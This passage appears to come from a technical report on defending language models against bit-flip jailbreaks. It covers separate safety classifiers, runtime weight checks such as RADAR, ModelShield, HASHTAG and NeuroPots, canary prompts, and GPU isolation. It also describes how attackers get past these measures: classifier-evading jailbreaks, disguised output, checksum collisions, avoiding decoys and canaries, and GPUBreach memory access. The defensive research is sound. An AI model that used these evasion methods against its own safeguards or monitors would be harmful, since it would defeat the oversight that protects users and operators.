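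Having the main model check its own answers doesn't create the same barrier, because the check would run on the altered weights. Self-checking also lowered the conversation score of an intact Llama 2 7B from 6.4 to 1.3 out of 10 in tests by Xu and colleagues, apparently because the model so often classified harmless answers as harmful.

The protection a separate classifier gives depends on its quality. In *Cascade*, Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2026) tested a version of Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, alongside a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The classifier blocked 63% of the unsafe requests that the Llama model failed to refuse. An operator who relied on it after a bit-flip jailbreak would recover much, but not all, of the lost protection.

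Disguising an exchange from a classifier can make the model's answers less useful. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how two ways of hiding harmful content from a classifier affected Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. They also cite earlier evidence that a system's resistance to prompt attacks depends more on the strength of its classifier than on that of its main model. If that also holds for an altered model, flipping its bits would gain an attacker little on the topics that a strong classifier covers.

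### When both models share a GPU

Much of this advantage disappears if the classifier runs on the same GPU as the main model. An attacker who shares that GPU and has found its weak memory cells could use them against both. On the A6000, Coalson and colleagues reused two cells for every flip, so attacking a second model might take more time but no more weak cells. Many open classifiers are also language models with public weights, so an attacker could search offline for bits to flip. It is unclear whether stopping a classifier from flagging harmful text would take more or fewer flips than removing a model's refusals.

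Attackers can target the classifier's input as well as its weights. Banerjee and colleagues describe an attack that uses memory faults to change the classifier's copy of a request while the main model receives the original. They calculated overall success rates of 57% to 77% using other researchers' published flip rates, but did not measure them in a complete attack on hardware.

Running the classifier on a separate machine that runs no outside programs would keep the attacker from accessing its memory. The operator would then have to pay for the extra hardware and accept some delay while text passes between the machines.

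### Cost and wrongful refusals

Coalson and colleagues did not test a separate classifier. They describe defences that use a second model to detect or steer harmful outputs as effective but expensive. The cost has since fallen a great deal. The 2025 version of Constitutional Classifiers added 23% to the computing cost and refused 0.38% of real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues compared four later arrangements, using the cost of the first as the baseline:

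| Arrangement | Computing cost of the safeguards | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attack attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier for requests, one for answers | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier first, a better one for flagged exchanges | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| A probe on the main model first, a classifier for flagged exchanges | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

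The arrangement that used the least computation did best against prompt attacks, but it is also the least separate from the main model. Its first stage is a probe, a simple formula that uses the main model's activations to estimate whether an exchange is harmful. Only about 5.5% of traffic went on to the external classifier, and the probe still supplied slightly more than half of the final score for those exchanges. If bit flips changed the activations so that the probe missed a harmful exchange, that exchange would never reach the classifier.

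Nobody has tested whether this happens. Coalson and colleagues found that harmful and harmless prompts still produced distinct activations in the altered Qwen2 7B, which is encouraging. But in the middle layers, the activations for harmful prompts had moved away from those of the intact model, so a probe trained on the intact model might not detect them. An operator worried about bit flips may therefore prefer the two external classifiers, even though they cost about eight times as much.

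A low average refusal rate can hide many wrongful blocks on particular subjects. Anthropic tuned the safeguards cautiously when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. They triggered in less than 5% of sessions, and the system then passed the request to a less capable model. In Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a journalist describes triggering the safeguards by asking "What is protein?" The safeguards also interfered with independent testing. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.2% to 55.6%.

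Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company at first blocked nearly all biology questions so it could release the model sooner for other uses. In August it retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, which cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. If bit flips have altered the main model, passing a request on may be better than simply refusing it, because the weaker model has its own weights and may still refuse.

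### How well deployed classifiers hold up

Cunningham and colleagues invited people to attack the arrangement that needed the least computation while it protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. In about 1,700 hours, the testers found one serious weakness, and no single method produced detailed answers to all eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) presented an automated attack that beat both Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier on OpenAI's GPT-5. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), the same attack got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests past the deployed classifier on three Claude models, and the models lost less than 5% of their ability.

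This kind of attack takes skill and many attempts, so a classifier can still be useful. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute says that its testers found weaknesses in every system they examined, but that one of two models released six months apart took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other. More recently, the institute's team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

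Strong protection often covers only a few subjects. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. A model altered by bit flips could still write threats or help with fraud if the classifier checking its output were trained only on weapons.

No published test has tried these classifiers on a bit-flipped main model. The closest evidence is in *Trojan-Speak* (2026), which describes a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 that researchers fine-tuned to get harmful answers past Anthropic's classifiers, with little loss of ability. A couple of dozen bit flips probably cannot teach a model a new way to disguise its output, as fine-tuning can. An attacker limited to bit flips would more likely have to put instructions for the disguise in the prompt, and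 the altered model would have to be capable enough to follow them.

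## Detecting changed weights while the model runs

A bit-flip jailbreak changes the model's weights, even if its ordinary answers look normal. Software that compares the weights in memory with a trusted record could find the first flipped bit and reload the model, which would undo the attack. The operator doesn't need to know the attacker's goal, but the check must cover the altered weight and run before a harmful answer is sent.

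### Signed files and hashes at loading

Many developers publish a hash of each model file, which is a short code calculated from all the file's bytes. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. The developer can also sign the hash with a private key, so anyone with the matching public key can confirm where the file came from. If somebody tampers with the file on a server or a disk, its hash no longer matches the published one and the operator can refuse to load it.

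This protection ends once the model is in memory. A Rowhammer attacker flips bits in the GPU's memory and never touches the file, so an operator who checked the file again during the attack would find it intact.

The operator can't simply compare the weights in memory with the file's hash. Loading software often converts the weights to another format or splits them among several GPUs, so the bytes differ even when nothing is wrong. A runtime check needs its own record of the converted weights, made from a clean copy. If the record were made after an attack, the altered weights would pass the check.

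### RADAR

In a typical runtime check, software divides the weights into groups before deployment and stores a short signature for each. While the model runs, the software recalculates the signatures from the weights in memory and compares them with the stored ones. If a signature differs, the software repairs that group or reloads the model.

Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, designed a check of this kind for 8-bit image classifiers. They wanted to stop attacks that destroy a classifier's accuracy, and began by running such an attack 100 times on each of two networks, with ten flips per run. The attack chose the top bit of a weight for all 1,000 flips in one network and for 913 of the 1,000 in the other. They therefore built a signature that reacts mainly to top bits. It adds up the stored integers in a group to get M, and keeps only two bits:

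S_A = ⌊M / 256⌋ mod 2 and S_B = ⌊M / 128⌋ mod 2

Flipping one top bit changes M by 128, which always changes S_B. Two such flips in the same direction change M by 256, which leaves S_B alone but changes S_A. A toy group of four weights shows what this catches and what it misses:

| Change | Weights | M | S_A, S_B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12, −5, 30, 7 | 44 | 0, 0 | |
| Top bit of the first weight | −116, −5, 30, 7 | −84 | 1, 1 | Caught |
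| Top bits of the first and third | −116, −5, −98, 7 | −212 | 1, 0 | Caught |
| Top bits of the first and second | −116, 123, 30, 7 | 44 | 0, 0 | Missed |
| Second-highest bit of the first | 76, −5, 30, 7 | 108 | 0, 0 | Missed |

RADAR uses two secrets to make cancelling pairs harder to find. A secret key determines whether the software adds or subtracts each weight. If it subtracts the second weight in the toy group, the intact sum is 54. The pair of flips that went unnoticed before now changes the sum to −202 and the signature to 1, 0. RADAR also builds each group from weights spaced a secret distance apart across the layer. An attacker who doesn't know the spacing will usually put the second flip in a different group, where it causes its own mismatch.

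On ResNet-18, a network that classifies photographs, RADAR detected an average of about 9.6 flips out of 10. It then set every weight in the affected groups to zero, which works fairly well because most weights are already close to zero. Ten flips had cut accuracy from 69.8% to 0.2%, and the repair raised it to 60.7% with groups of 512 weights or 66.3% with groups of 128. For the larger groups, the signatures took 5.6 kilobytes and the check added 1.8% to the running time on a simulated Arm processor.

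Li and colleagues also considered an attacker who avoids top bits. On the smaller network, that attacker needed about 30 flips to do as much damage as 10 top-bit flips, and a third signature bit could detect these flips. A float16 model would need a different signature that covers at least the top two exponent bits.

### Why short signatures have collisions

A group of 512 eight-bit weights can hold 2^4096 different patterns, but a two-bit signature has only four possible values, so a huge number of patterns share each signature. A change goes undetected when the altered group has the same signature as the original, which is called a collision. If a signature of b bits responds to changes as if at random, it misses one change in 2^b, or one in 4 for two bits, one in 256 for eight, and about one in 18 billion billion for 64.

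An attacker who knows the formula can calculate the signature of each planned set of flips offline and use only sets that leave it unchanged. Liu and Chen got past RADAR this way in *Rotated Robustness* when they recreated their three one-bit failures. Each time, they flipped one more bit in the same group to restore the signature. Their attacker knew the key and the grouping, which RADAR is supposed to keep secret, so the result is only weak evidence that an attacker without them could do the same.

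A message authentication code closes this gap by mixing a secret key into a cryptographic calculation, so an attacker without the key cannot work out whether a planned change would go unnoticed. The attacker can only guess, and each wrong guess raises an alarm. RADAR's key gives much weaker protection because the result is still a simple sum, and two top-bit flips in the same group cancel out for about half of all keys. However, a message authentication code takes far more computation per byte than a simple sum, and the operator has to keep the key somewhere the attacker cannot read it.

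### ModelShield and the cost of hashing everything

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2021) measured that overhead on a GPU in *ModelShield*. Their software hashes every layer of an image classifier after each run and compares the hashes with stored ones before it sends the result to the user. If they differ, it reloads the weights. The software checks after the run because an earlier check would leave the attacker time to flip a bit before the calculation. An attacker who altered a weight and restored it before the check would escape detection, but Guo and colleagues argue that this is impossible because a memory cell flips in only one direction.

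They compared SHA-256 with xxHash, a much faster hash that makes no claim to resist deliberate forgery:

| Network | Time to classify one image | Extra time, SHA-256 | Extra time, xxHash | Extra time, xxHash in a tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 17.1 ms | 28.7 ms | 0.92 ms | 0.02 ms |
| MobileNetV2 | 19.5 ms | 74.3 ms | 12.5 ms | 0.19 ms |
| VGG-11 | 21.0 ms | 164.2 ms | 22.1 ms | 0.37 ms |

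With SHA-256, the largest network took almost nine times as long. Adding a key would change that little, because the standard keyed version requires nearly the same computation.

The last column is so low because of how it spreads the work. A hash normally processes its input in order, one block after another, which leaves most of a GPU idle. ModelShield splits a layer of n blocks into c chunks, hashes all the chunks at once, and then hashes the c results together. If each step takes time t, the total is

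(n/c − 1) × t + (c − 1) × t

which is smallest when c = √n. For a layer of a million blocks, this reduces 999,999 steps to 1,998.

ModelShield uses no key and keeps its hashes in ordinary memory beside the weights. Changing one weight bit changes about half the bits of the hash, some from 0 to 1 and others from 1 to 0. Guo and colleagues argue that an attacker could not change the stored hash to match, because the cells in one memory row all flip the same way. That argument is weaker when GPU-sharing software moves a model in memory, since cells in other rows may flip the other way. It also doesn't cover an attacker who leaves the stored hash alone and searches for weight flips that produce the same hash. SHA-256 would defeat that search, but xxHash isn't guaranteed to.

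Guo and colleagues tested ModelShield only against attacks on accuracy. But it covers every bit of every weight, so a flip that removes refusals should change the hash like any other. The operator would also have to hash the normalisation weights and scale factors.

### Checking only the layers that matter most

Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, save time by hashing only a few layers. They built it for image classifiers on small devices. For each weight p, they estimate how much reversing its sign would change the loss L, a measure of the network's errors:

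sensitivity of p = (p × ∂L/∂p)²

A layer's score is the average of its five most sensitive weights, and HASHTAG hashes the layers with the highest scores. It uses an 8-bit Pearson hash, which reads the weights one byte at a time and updates the hash h with each new byte x:

new h = T(h XOR x)

Here XOR compares two numbers bit by bit, and T is a shuffled list of the numbers from 0 to 255. T never gives the same output for two different inputs, so changing a single weight always changes the final hash. If several weights in a layer change, their effects cancel out with a probability of 1 in 256. HASHTAG also feeds the weights into the hash in a secret order, so an attacker cannot look for changes that cancel out.

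HASHTAG detected all 50 attacks on each of six image classifiers by checking between one and five layers. The check added less than 1% to the running time on an embedded GPU. Javaheripi and Koushanfar assume the attacker may know which layers HASHTAG checks, but the attack in their tests was not designed to avoid those layers.

The most sensitive layers are also less predictable than this result suggests. In *NeuroPots*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2023) ran a similar attack three times on one of the same networks, ResNet-20, with different input data, and no layer received a flip in all three runs. Jailbreak flips also have many possible locations. When Coalson and colleagues ranked candidate flips in Llama 2 7B, less than a quarter of the best ones came from the first ten of its 32 blocks in most rounds, and between a third and nearly two thirds came from the middle twelve. An operator could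 score layers by their effect on refusals instead of accuracy, but an attacker who knew the chosen layers could still look for flips in the others.

### Decoy neurons

NeuroPots tries to control where the attacker strikes. It picks a few neurons as decoys, multiplies the activation o of each by a factor γ and divides the weights that follow it by γ. The output stays the same, apart from rounding, because (w/γ) × γo = wo. But if an attacker now changes one of those weights by δ, the output becomes

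(w/γ + δ) × γo = wo + γδo

The flip therefore has γ times its usual effect, so an attacker searching for damaging flips is likely to choose it. Software needs to check only the weights attached to decoys, and it can restore altered ones from a small clean copy in protected memory.

Liu and colleagues tested six 8-bit networks, five for images and one for speech. Decoys made up less than 1% of the neurons in most of them. They ran seven attacks 50 times each on every network, and NeuroPots detected them all. One attack makes the network misclassify a single kind of image without affecting the others, which makes it the closest to a jailbreak. Four others were designed to avoid decoys, for instance by skipping the weights with the strongest effects. Restoring the decoy weights brought accuracy back to within 3 points of the original in 85% to 90% of the ordinary attacks and 75% to 82% of those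 designed to avoid decoys. The defence added 1% to 10% to the running time, and the decoys lowered accuracy by up to 2 points.

An attacker who knows where the decoys are can avoid them all. Liu and colleagues responded by adding more decoys and making other sensitive neurons less sensitive. On ResNet-20, these changes raised the number of flips such an attacker needed from 14 to between 82 and 243, depending on the number of decoys, but they did not detect the attack.

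Later research has looked for better decoys. *Crossfire* (2025), a defence for networks that process graphs, criticises NeuroPots for choosing neurons at random, because this can miss important neurons or pick ones that are never active. *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (2025) found that a network trained to have fewer sensitive weights needed 60% to 80% fewer decoys for the same protection.

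Decoys may work less well against a jailbreak. This is because a decoy amplifies the damage to every answer in which its neuron is active, and a jailbreak search rejects flips that damage ordinary answers. Decoys also conflict with rotation, which spreads out the large activations that decoys create. Coalson and colleagues note that HASHTAG and NeuroPots monitor the weights that matter for classification accuracy, which may not be those that matter for refusals. They did not test any of these four runtime checks against their attack.

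### Why checking costs so much during decode

Most measurements of runtime checks come from small image networks, but Liu and Chen also ran RADAR on language models, using an H200 GPU and groups of 512 weights. They processed eight conversations at once, each with a prompt of about 2,000 tokens. The milliseconds added by the check follow from their percentages:

| Model | Prefill, no check | Added by RADAR | One decode step, no check | Added by RADAR |
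|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 33 ms | 0.7 ms (2.2%) | 4.3 ms | None measurable |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 202 ms | 7 ms (3.4%) | 13.9 ms | 4 ms (31.9%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 912 ms | 40 ms (4.4%) | 35.7 ms | 44 ms (123.0%) |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 1,525 ms | 75 ms (4.9%) | 55.4 ms | 72 ms (130.8%) |

On the two largest models, the check takes about as long in decode as in prefill, because it reads every weight once per pass through the model, however many tokens the pass handles. In prefill, one pass handles all 16,384 prompt tokens, so the check's 40 milliseconds add relatively little time. In decode, one pass produces only one token for each of the eight conversations, and an extra 40 milliseconds more than doubles the time. This problem didn't arise in RADAR's original tests because an image classifier needs only one pass per image.

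A better program could probably make the check much faster. An H200 can read about 4.8 terabytes per second from its memory, so reading the 6.5 gigabytes of weights that the check covers in Qwen2.5 7B should take about 1.4 milliseconds. The measured check took about thirty times as long. It read the weights once for the check and then again for the multiplication. RADAR's original design avoids the second read by checking weights that the processor has already fetched for the calculation.

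### How often to check

The operator can also check less often. Suppose one scan of the weights takes t seconds, and the software starts a new scan after every T seconds of normal work. Then

extra time = t / T

longest time a flip can go unnoticed = T + t

The second formula describes a flip that lands just after the scan has passed its weight. For Qwen2.5 7B at the decode speed in the table, the options look like this:

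| Time between scans | Extra time, measured scan (44 ms) | Extra time, scan at full memory speed (1.4 ms) | Tokens written between scans, per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decode step | 123% | 4% | 1 |
| 1 second | 4.4% | 0.14% | 28 |
| 10 seconds | 0.4% | 0.014% | 280 |
| 1 minute | 0.07% | 0.002% | 1,680 |

Even the slow scan adds less than 5% to the running time if it runs once a second, and a jailbroken model could write only a sentence or two before the software detected the change. With a minute between scans, the model could finish several answers. Larger models take longer to scan. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model in float16 take up 140 gigabytes, so a scan at full memory speed takes about 29 milliseconds, and one scan per second adds about 3% to the running time.

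A service could apply ModelShield's rule of checking before sending here by holding back each second's text until the next scan finds no change in the weights. Users would see the answer slightly late, but they would receive no text generated with altered weights unless the attacker had found a collision.

The attacker also needs time to make the flips. Liu and colleagues cite an attack on an image network that took 66 seconds to make 13 flips. A scan every second, or even every ten, would probably find the first flips long before such an attack finished. In the attack on the A6000 GPU, the attacker reused a memory cell to make the second flip. Checking the model each time the sharing software moved it back into memory would have found the first flip before the attacker could do this.

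### Where to keep the trusted record

A check is reliable only if an attacker cannot change the record it uses. RADAR and HASHTAG keep their records in memory on the processor chip itself, which Rowhammer cannot reach. Fitting the record there is easy for a small image network but harder for a language model. At two bits per 512 weights, the signatures for Qwen2.5 7B take up about 3 megabytes. Javaheripi and Koushanfar argue that Rowhammer could hardly hit a record of less than 5 kilobytes even in ordinary memory, but the record for Qwen2.5 7B is about 600 times that size.

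Short signatures need the most protection. An attacker who can reach RADAR's record would have to alter at most two bits of it to hide a flip, compared with about half the bits of a long hash. NeuroPots keeps its clean weights in a trusted execution environment, which the processor isolates from other programs. Ordinary server memory is a poor substitute, because Coalson and colleagues report that common types are orders of magnitude more vulnerable to Rowhammer than the GPU memory they attacked.

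Attackers can also target the checking software, since it too runs from memory. Chen, Yuan and colleagues studied models compiled into standalone programs. They found that existing defences could not protect these programs, because the compiled form gives attackers new places to flip bits.

### Zeroing and reloading

RADAR sets a damaged group of weights to zero because this is almost instant and needs no copy of the original weights. Zeroing can do more harm than the errors it removes. Liu and Chen flipped each bit of four language models with a probability of 3 in 10,000, in 1,000 trials per model. Without a defence, perplexity rose above 100 in at most 3.4% of trials. With RADAR, it rose above 100 in every trial and in the worst cases exceeded 100,000 on all four models. At that error rate, about one group of 512 weights in seven contains a flipped top bit, so RADAR zeroes a large part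 of the model.

Against a jailbreak with 25 flips, RADAR would zero at most 25 groups, or 12,800 weights out of billions. But for each flip it detects, it zeroes all 512 weights in the group, although the flip changed only one, and these changes persist too. An attacker who knew the grouping might be able to use the repair to delete weights that support refusals.

Reloading restores the exact weights but pauses the service. The operator can keep the pause short by replacing only the damaged layer. The signed file is useful again here because its hash confirms that the replacement is clean. GPU-sharing software also makes a copy when it moves an idle model out of GPU memory, but that copy is not a safe source because it includes any flips the model had at the time.

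### Canary prompts

An operator can also test the model's behaviour with canary prompts, which are harmful requests that the intact model reliably refuses. Software sends them at intervals among the real requests and reloads the weights if the model answers one. This detects a general loss of refusals wherever the flips are, including in numbers that a checksum doesn't cover.

A few canaries should be enough against an attack like *PRISONBREAK*. If an altered model answers a share p of harmful requests, the chance that it refuses all n canaries is

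(1 − p)^n

if each refusal is independent of the others. At a success rate of 80%, about the lowest in the simulated attacks, a jailbroken model would refuse all of five canaries about once in 3,000 tests. Refusals of similar requests tend to go together, so the real figure would be higher, and the canaries should cover different subjects.

An attacker who knows the canaries can search for flips that leave those refusals in place. A well-known public collection of harmful requests would therefore be a poor choice, and a large private set that changes often would be better. Secrecy doesn't help against a jailbreak that works only on requests containing a certain trigger word, as Flip-Agent does, because the model would still refuse every canary without that word. A service that runs many copies of a model also has to test each one, since the attacker may have altered only the copy on one GPU.

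### Comparing answers with a reference copy

An operator can use real traffic to test for changed weights by keeping a second, trusted copy of the model on another machine that the attacker can't reach. The second copy processes a user's prompt and the finished answer, and calculates the probability that it would have produced each token. If the first copy repeatedly produced tokens that were very unlikely under the second, their weights probably differ.

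This takes much less time than writing the answer twice, because the reference copy can process all the tokens in one pass, as in prefill. In Liu and Chen's measurements of Qwen2.5 7B without a defence, prefill took about 0.06 milliseconds per token and decode took 4.5, so checking an answer takes about one eightieth of the time needed to write it. Reading the prompt again adds to the checking time.

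Two intact copies don't agree perfectly, because rounding varies slightly with the GPU and the number of conversations processed at once, so the comparison has to tolerate small differences. Many recent methods aim to show customers whether a provider has secretly switched to a smaller or more heavily quantised model. Such a switch alters almost every answer a little, and the evidence builds up over many tokens. A bit-flip jailbreak is harder to spot in ordinary answers, because the attacker chooses flips that change those answers as little as possible.

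The two copies should differ most on harmful requests. If the altered model starts its answer with "Sure" and the reference copy, which would more likely refuse, gives that word a probability of 1%, a single answer can be strong evidence that the weights have changed, but only if the operator checks it. If the service compares only one answer in a hundred, chosen at random, an attacker can expect to get about a hundred harmful answers before the service checks one. The operator can avoid this by checking every answer or by using a classifier to select the sensitive ones.

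## Keeping an attacker away from the model's memory

Runtime checks detect a bit flip only after it has happened. An operator can also try to keep the attacker from reaching the weights, which for Rowhammer means keeping other people's programs out of the memory rows near them.

### What the attack on a real GPU relied on

Coalson and colleagues assumed that two customers shared the A6000 by time-slicing, in which the GPU runs one customer's program for a moment and then switches to the other's. Both customers' data can stay in memory during the switches. The attacker had no special privileges, and the operating system kept the two programs apart as intended.

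The attacker also had to get the right weight into a weak cell. RAPIDS Memory Manager, a widely used program, managed the GPU's memory. It saves time by reusing freed blocks immediately, so an attacker who frees a block containing a weak cell can expect the victim's data to be stored there.

The last condition was swapping, which let the attacker use the same two cells for every flip. When customers need more memory than the GPU has, the sharing software moves an idle program's data to the computer's main memory and brings it back later.

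### One customer per GPU

A Rowhammer attack on one GPU's memory chips cannot flip bits in another's, so giving each customer a whole GPU shuts out the attacker in this scenario. OSG (2026) told its sites in April to avoid sharing GPUs between customers. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the team behind GPUThor gave similar advice in August. It also notes that many cloud companies make their money by selling shared GPU time by the hour.

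Hosting a large model on unshared GPUs adds little cost, because a model with 70 billion parameters usually fills whole GPUs anyway. A small model that needs a third of a GPU would cost roughly three times as much to host this way.

A GPU used by only one customer still runs whatever that customer installs. The Next Web mentions downloaded models, software packages and the code that AI agents run in a sandbox, any of which could carry an attack. To get the full benefit of not sharing the GPU with other customers, the operator must reserve it for the model and run other code elsewhere.

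### Splitting one GPU into partitions

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides a GPU into partitions, each with its own processors and share of the memory. Memory chips group their rows into banks, and Rowhammer works only between rows of the same bank. MIG never puts two customers' data in the same bank, so an attacker could flip bits in their own partition but would have no rows next to the victim's.

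MIG partitions are less flexible than time-slicing because one customer cannot use another's idle share, and a large model may not fit in a partition. MIG is also found mainly on server GPUs, while researchers have demonstrated their attacks on workstation cards. Nobody seems to have published a Rowhammer test across MIG partitions.

The separation is not complete. In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) studied the GH200, which combines a CPU and a GPU. Its partitions share both the GPU's driver software and the counters that track memory use. A program in one partition could time how quickly the GPU moved the program's own data. From this, it could identify the language model running in another partition with around 90% accuracy and estimate the number of tokens that model processed to within about five on average. NVIDIA told the researchers that it did not consider this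 a security issue. The leak does not alter memory, but it could help an attacker find out which open model to prepare bit flips for.

### Unpredictable placement

A memory manager could delay reusing freed blocks or choose the next block at random. Either would make it harder for an attacker to steer a weight into a weak cell. The driver handles the A6000's 48 gigabytes of memory mostly in 2-megabyte blocks, which makes about 24,000 blocks. If only two of them contain a useful cell, a block placed at random has about a 1 in 12,000 chance of landing on one, and the attacker faces similar odds for every flip.

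Random placement protects less when weak cells are common. At the rate GPUThor achieved on the same type of GPU with ECC off, each block would contain more than 200 weak cells. Some weights would always lie in weak cells, but the attacker would have to find which ones and then repeat the search for useful flips, which takes days on a single GPU. Moving the model every day could outpace an attacker with one GPU, but perhaps not an attacker with dozens of GPUs.

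Holding back blocks of memory leaves them idle, and scattering data can slow address lookup. Coalson and colleagues say the overhead of such changes has limited their use in practice. They did not test any of these changes on a GPU.

### Empty rows between customers

The operator can also leave unused rows around the model, so that an attacker cannot hammer the rows next to it. In the attack on the A6000, each layer occupied one continuous block, and the attacker could reach only weights within about 2 megabytes of either end. A gap of that size at both ends would have put those weights out of reach.

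Llama 3 8B has 224 large weight matrices in its main layers. Surrounding each one with gaps would take about 0.9 gigabytes, or 6% of the space the model needs. Storing the whole model in one continuous region would require only two gaps, totalling 4 megabytes.

It is hard to know which rows are neighbours. In their *GPUThor* experiments, Lin and colleagues found flips in rows numbered up to 15 away from the row they hammered, because the numbering does not follow the physical order. One or two empty rows would therefore not be enough. Researchers have built systems of this kind for ordinary computer memory, but a GPU version would need support from NVIDIA's driver, and no published test shows how well one would work.

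### Limits on swapping

Without swapping, the two useful cells on the A6000 could have altered at most two weights at a time, and reloading the model elsewhere in memory would have erased those flips. Even the easiest model to jailbreak in simulation needed five flips. However, swapping lets customers share a GPU that could not hold all their data at once, so an operator who turns it off can serve fewer customers.

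A compromise might add very little overhead. A model's weights do not change while it answers questions, so the sharing software could delete them from the GPU when the model is idle, instead of copying them out, and later reload them from a clean copy. This would erase any flips and save a transfer. The clean copy would need a hash check, because main memory is also vulnerable to Rowhammer. This appears to be untested as a defence.

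Limits on swapping are also less effective if weak memory cells are common. At GPUThor's rate, a 14-gigabyte model would cover about 1.6 million weak cells at once, and the attacker might find enough useful bits without moving the model.

### GPUBreach and the IOMMU

An attacker can also use a bit flip to gain access to memory instead of changing a weight directly. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this in *GPUBreach* by attacking the GPU's page tables, which translate the addresses a program uses into physical locations in memory. These tables keep programs out of each other's memory, but the GPU stores them in the same memory as everything else. A flip in the attacker's own table can make an address point to another page table. The attacker can then edit that table and reach the entire GPU memory.

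The researchers assumed that ECC was off and that the attacker could run ordinary programs on the GPU. Their A6000 produced 34 flips in six memory banks. Nine were suitable, and the attack needed only one. Finding a suitable flip took about three hours on average, and the attack took 17 seconds. They used the attack to read secret keys and a language model's weights. By changing a single instruction in a mathematics library, they also cut the accuracy of five image classifiers from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%.

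They then took control of the host, the computer that contains the GPU. A GPU can read and write the host's main memory without going through the processor. The input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) restricts each device to the regions of memory that the operating system has assigned to it. With the IOMMU off, an attacker who controls the GPU can reach all of main memory.

GPUBreach worked with the IOMMU on. The attacker changed data in a memory region that the GPU was allowed to write to, where the driver trusts messages from the GPU without properly checking them. The resulting errors in the driver gave the attacker full administrator rights. GeForge, a similar attack from the same period, requires the IOMMU to be off, according to The Hacker News.

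The IOMMU is still worth turning on. According to NVIDIA's guidance on GPUThor, which OSG summarises, a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to the host. But it checks only requests that leave the GPU, so it cannot stop flips in weights already in GPU memory.

Lin and colleagues suggest that the driver treat everything from the GPU as untrusted. That would block the attack's route to the host but leave the attacker in control of GPU memory. To prevent the attack's first step, they propose keeping page tables away from users' data, or restricting the small memory blocks that the attack depends on. The restriction would make the attack need 16 to 256 times as much memory, but it could also make some accesses between the GPU and main memory up to 256 times slower. They did not test these measures.

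### When the number of flips no longer matters

Many defences against bit-flip jailbreaks, such as quantisation, work by making the attacker flip more bits. This does not hinder an attacker who can write freely to GPU memory, because they could edit billions of weights to remove the refusal direction, or replace the model with a version that never refuses. Reading the A6000's whole memory took more than ten seconds, so rewriting a model would probably take seconds or minutes. Nobody has published a jailbreak that works this way, but GPUBreach provides the access it would need.

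Keeping the weights secret would not help much, because the attacker could read them from memory. Any software on the same GPU is also at risk, including a safety classifier or a program that clips weights.

A runtime check could still detect the altered weights if the attacker cannot change the check or its record. Lin and colleagues altered library code partly because integrity checks easily detect changes to weights, so a thorough check would have to cover the code too. Once the attacker controls the host, the operator cannot trust any check that runs on it. A classifier or reference copy on another machine would keep working.

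### What encryption does to a flipped bit

Memory encryption scrambles data with a secret key before it reaches the memory chips and unscrambles it when the processor reads it back. An attacker can still flip bits, but encryption can make the effects impossible to plan. Common methods encrypt 16 bytes at a time, so flipping one bit of the scrambled data effectively randomizes all 16 bytes when they are unscrambled.

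In float16, 16 bytes hold eight weights. About half of all random float16 numbers are 2 or larger in size, far above most normal weights, and one in 32 is infinite or not a valid number. The chance that a single flip puts at least one such value among the eight weights is

1 − (31/32)^8 ≈ 22%

Twenty flips would almost certainly wreck the model, and an operator would notice. In an 8-bit integer model, the random weights would stay within their normal range and do less damage, but the attacker still could not choose their values.

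Encryption gives much less protection if the hardware only combines the data with a secret stream of bits, because flipping an encrypted bit then flips the same bit of the weight. The attack works whenever the encrypted bit has the value that the weak cell can flip, which is about half the time. To catch such changes, the hardware also has to check a message authentication code on every read, which takes extra memory and slows down access.

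### Confidential computing on GPUs

Cloud companies offer encryption as part of confidential computing, which protects a customer's data from the cloud company itself and from other customers. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a typical system. Intel's processor hardware encrypts the customer's main memory and detects tampering. NVIDIA's hardware extends the protection to the GPU and encrypts the connections between the chips.

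Sources disagree about whether NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory. *CloakLM* (2026) says that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs control who can read the memory but store the weights unencrypted, because encryption would slow down every access. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) agrees about the H100, a Hopper GPU, but says that the Blackwell B100 encrypts its memory. The *CloakLM* account is more recent and gives a technical reason, so an operator should not count on Blackwell memory being encrypted without confirmation from NVIDIA.

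NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says the newer Vera Rubin system protects GPU memory at up to 98% of normal performance, and VentureBeat reports that the system encrypts every connection between its chips. Neither description establishes that the data held in the memory chips is encrypted or authenticated. Access control alone does not stop Rowhammer, because the attack needs no access to the victim's data.

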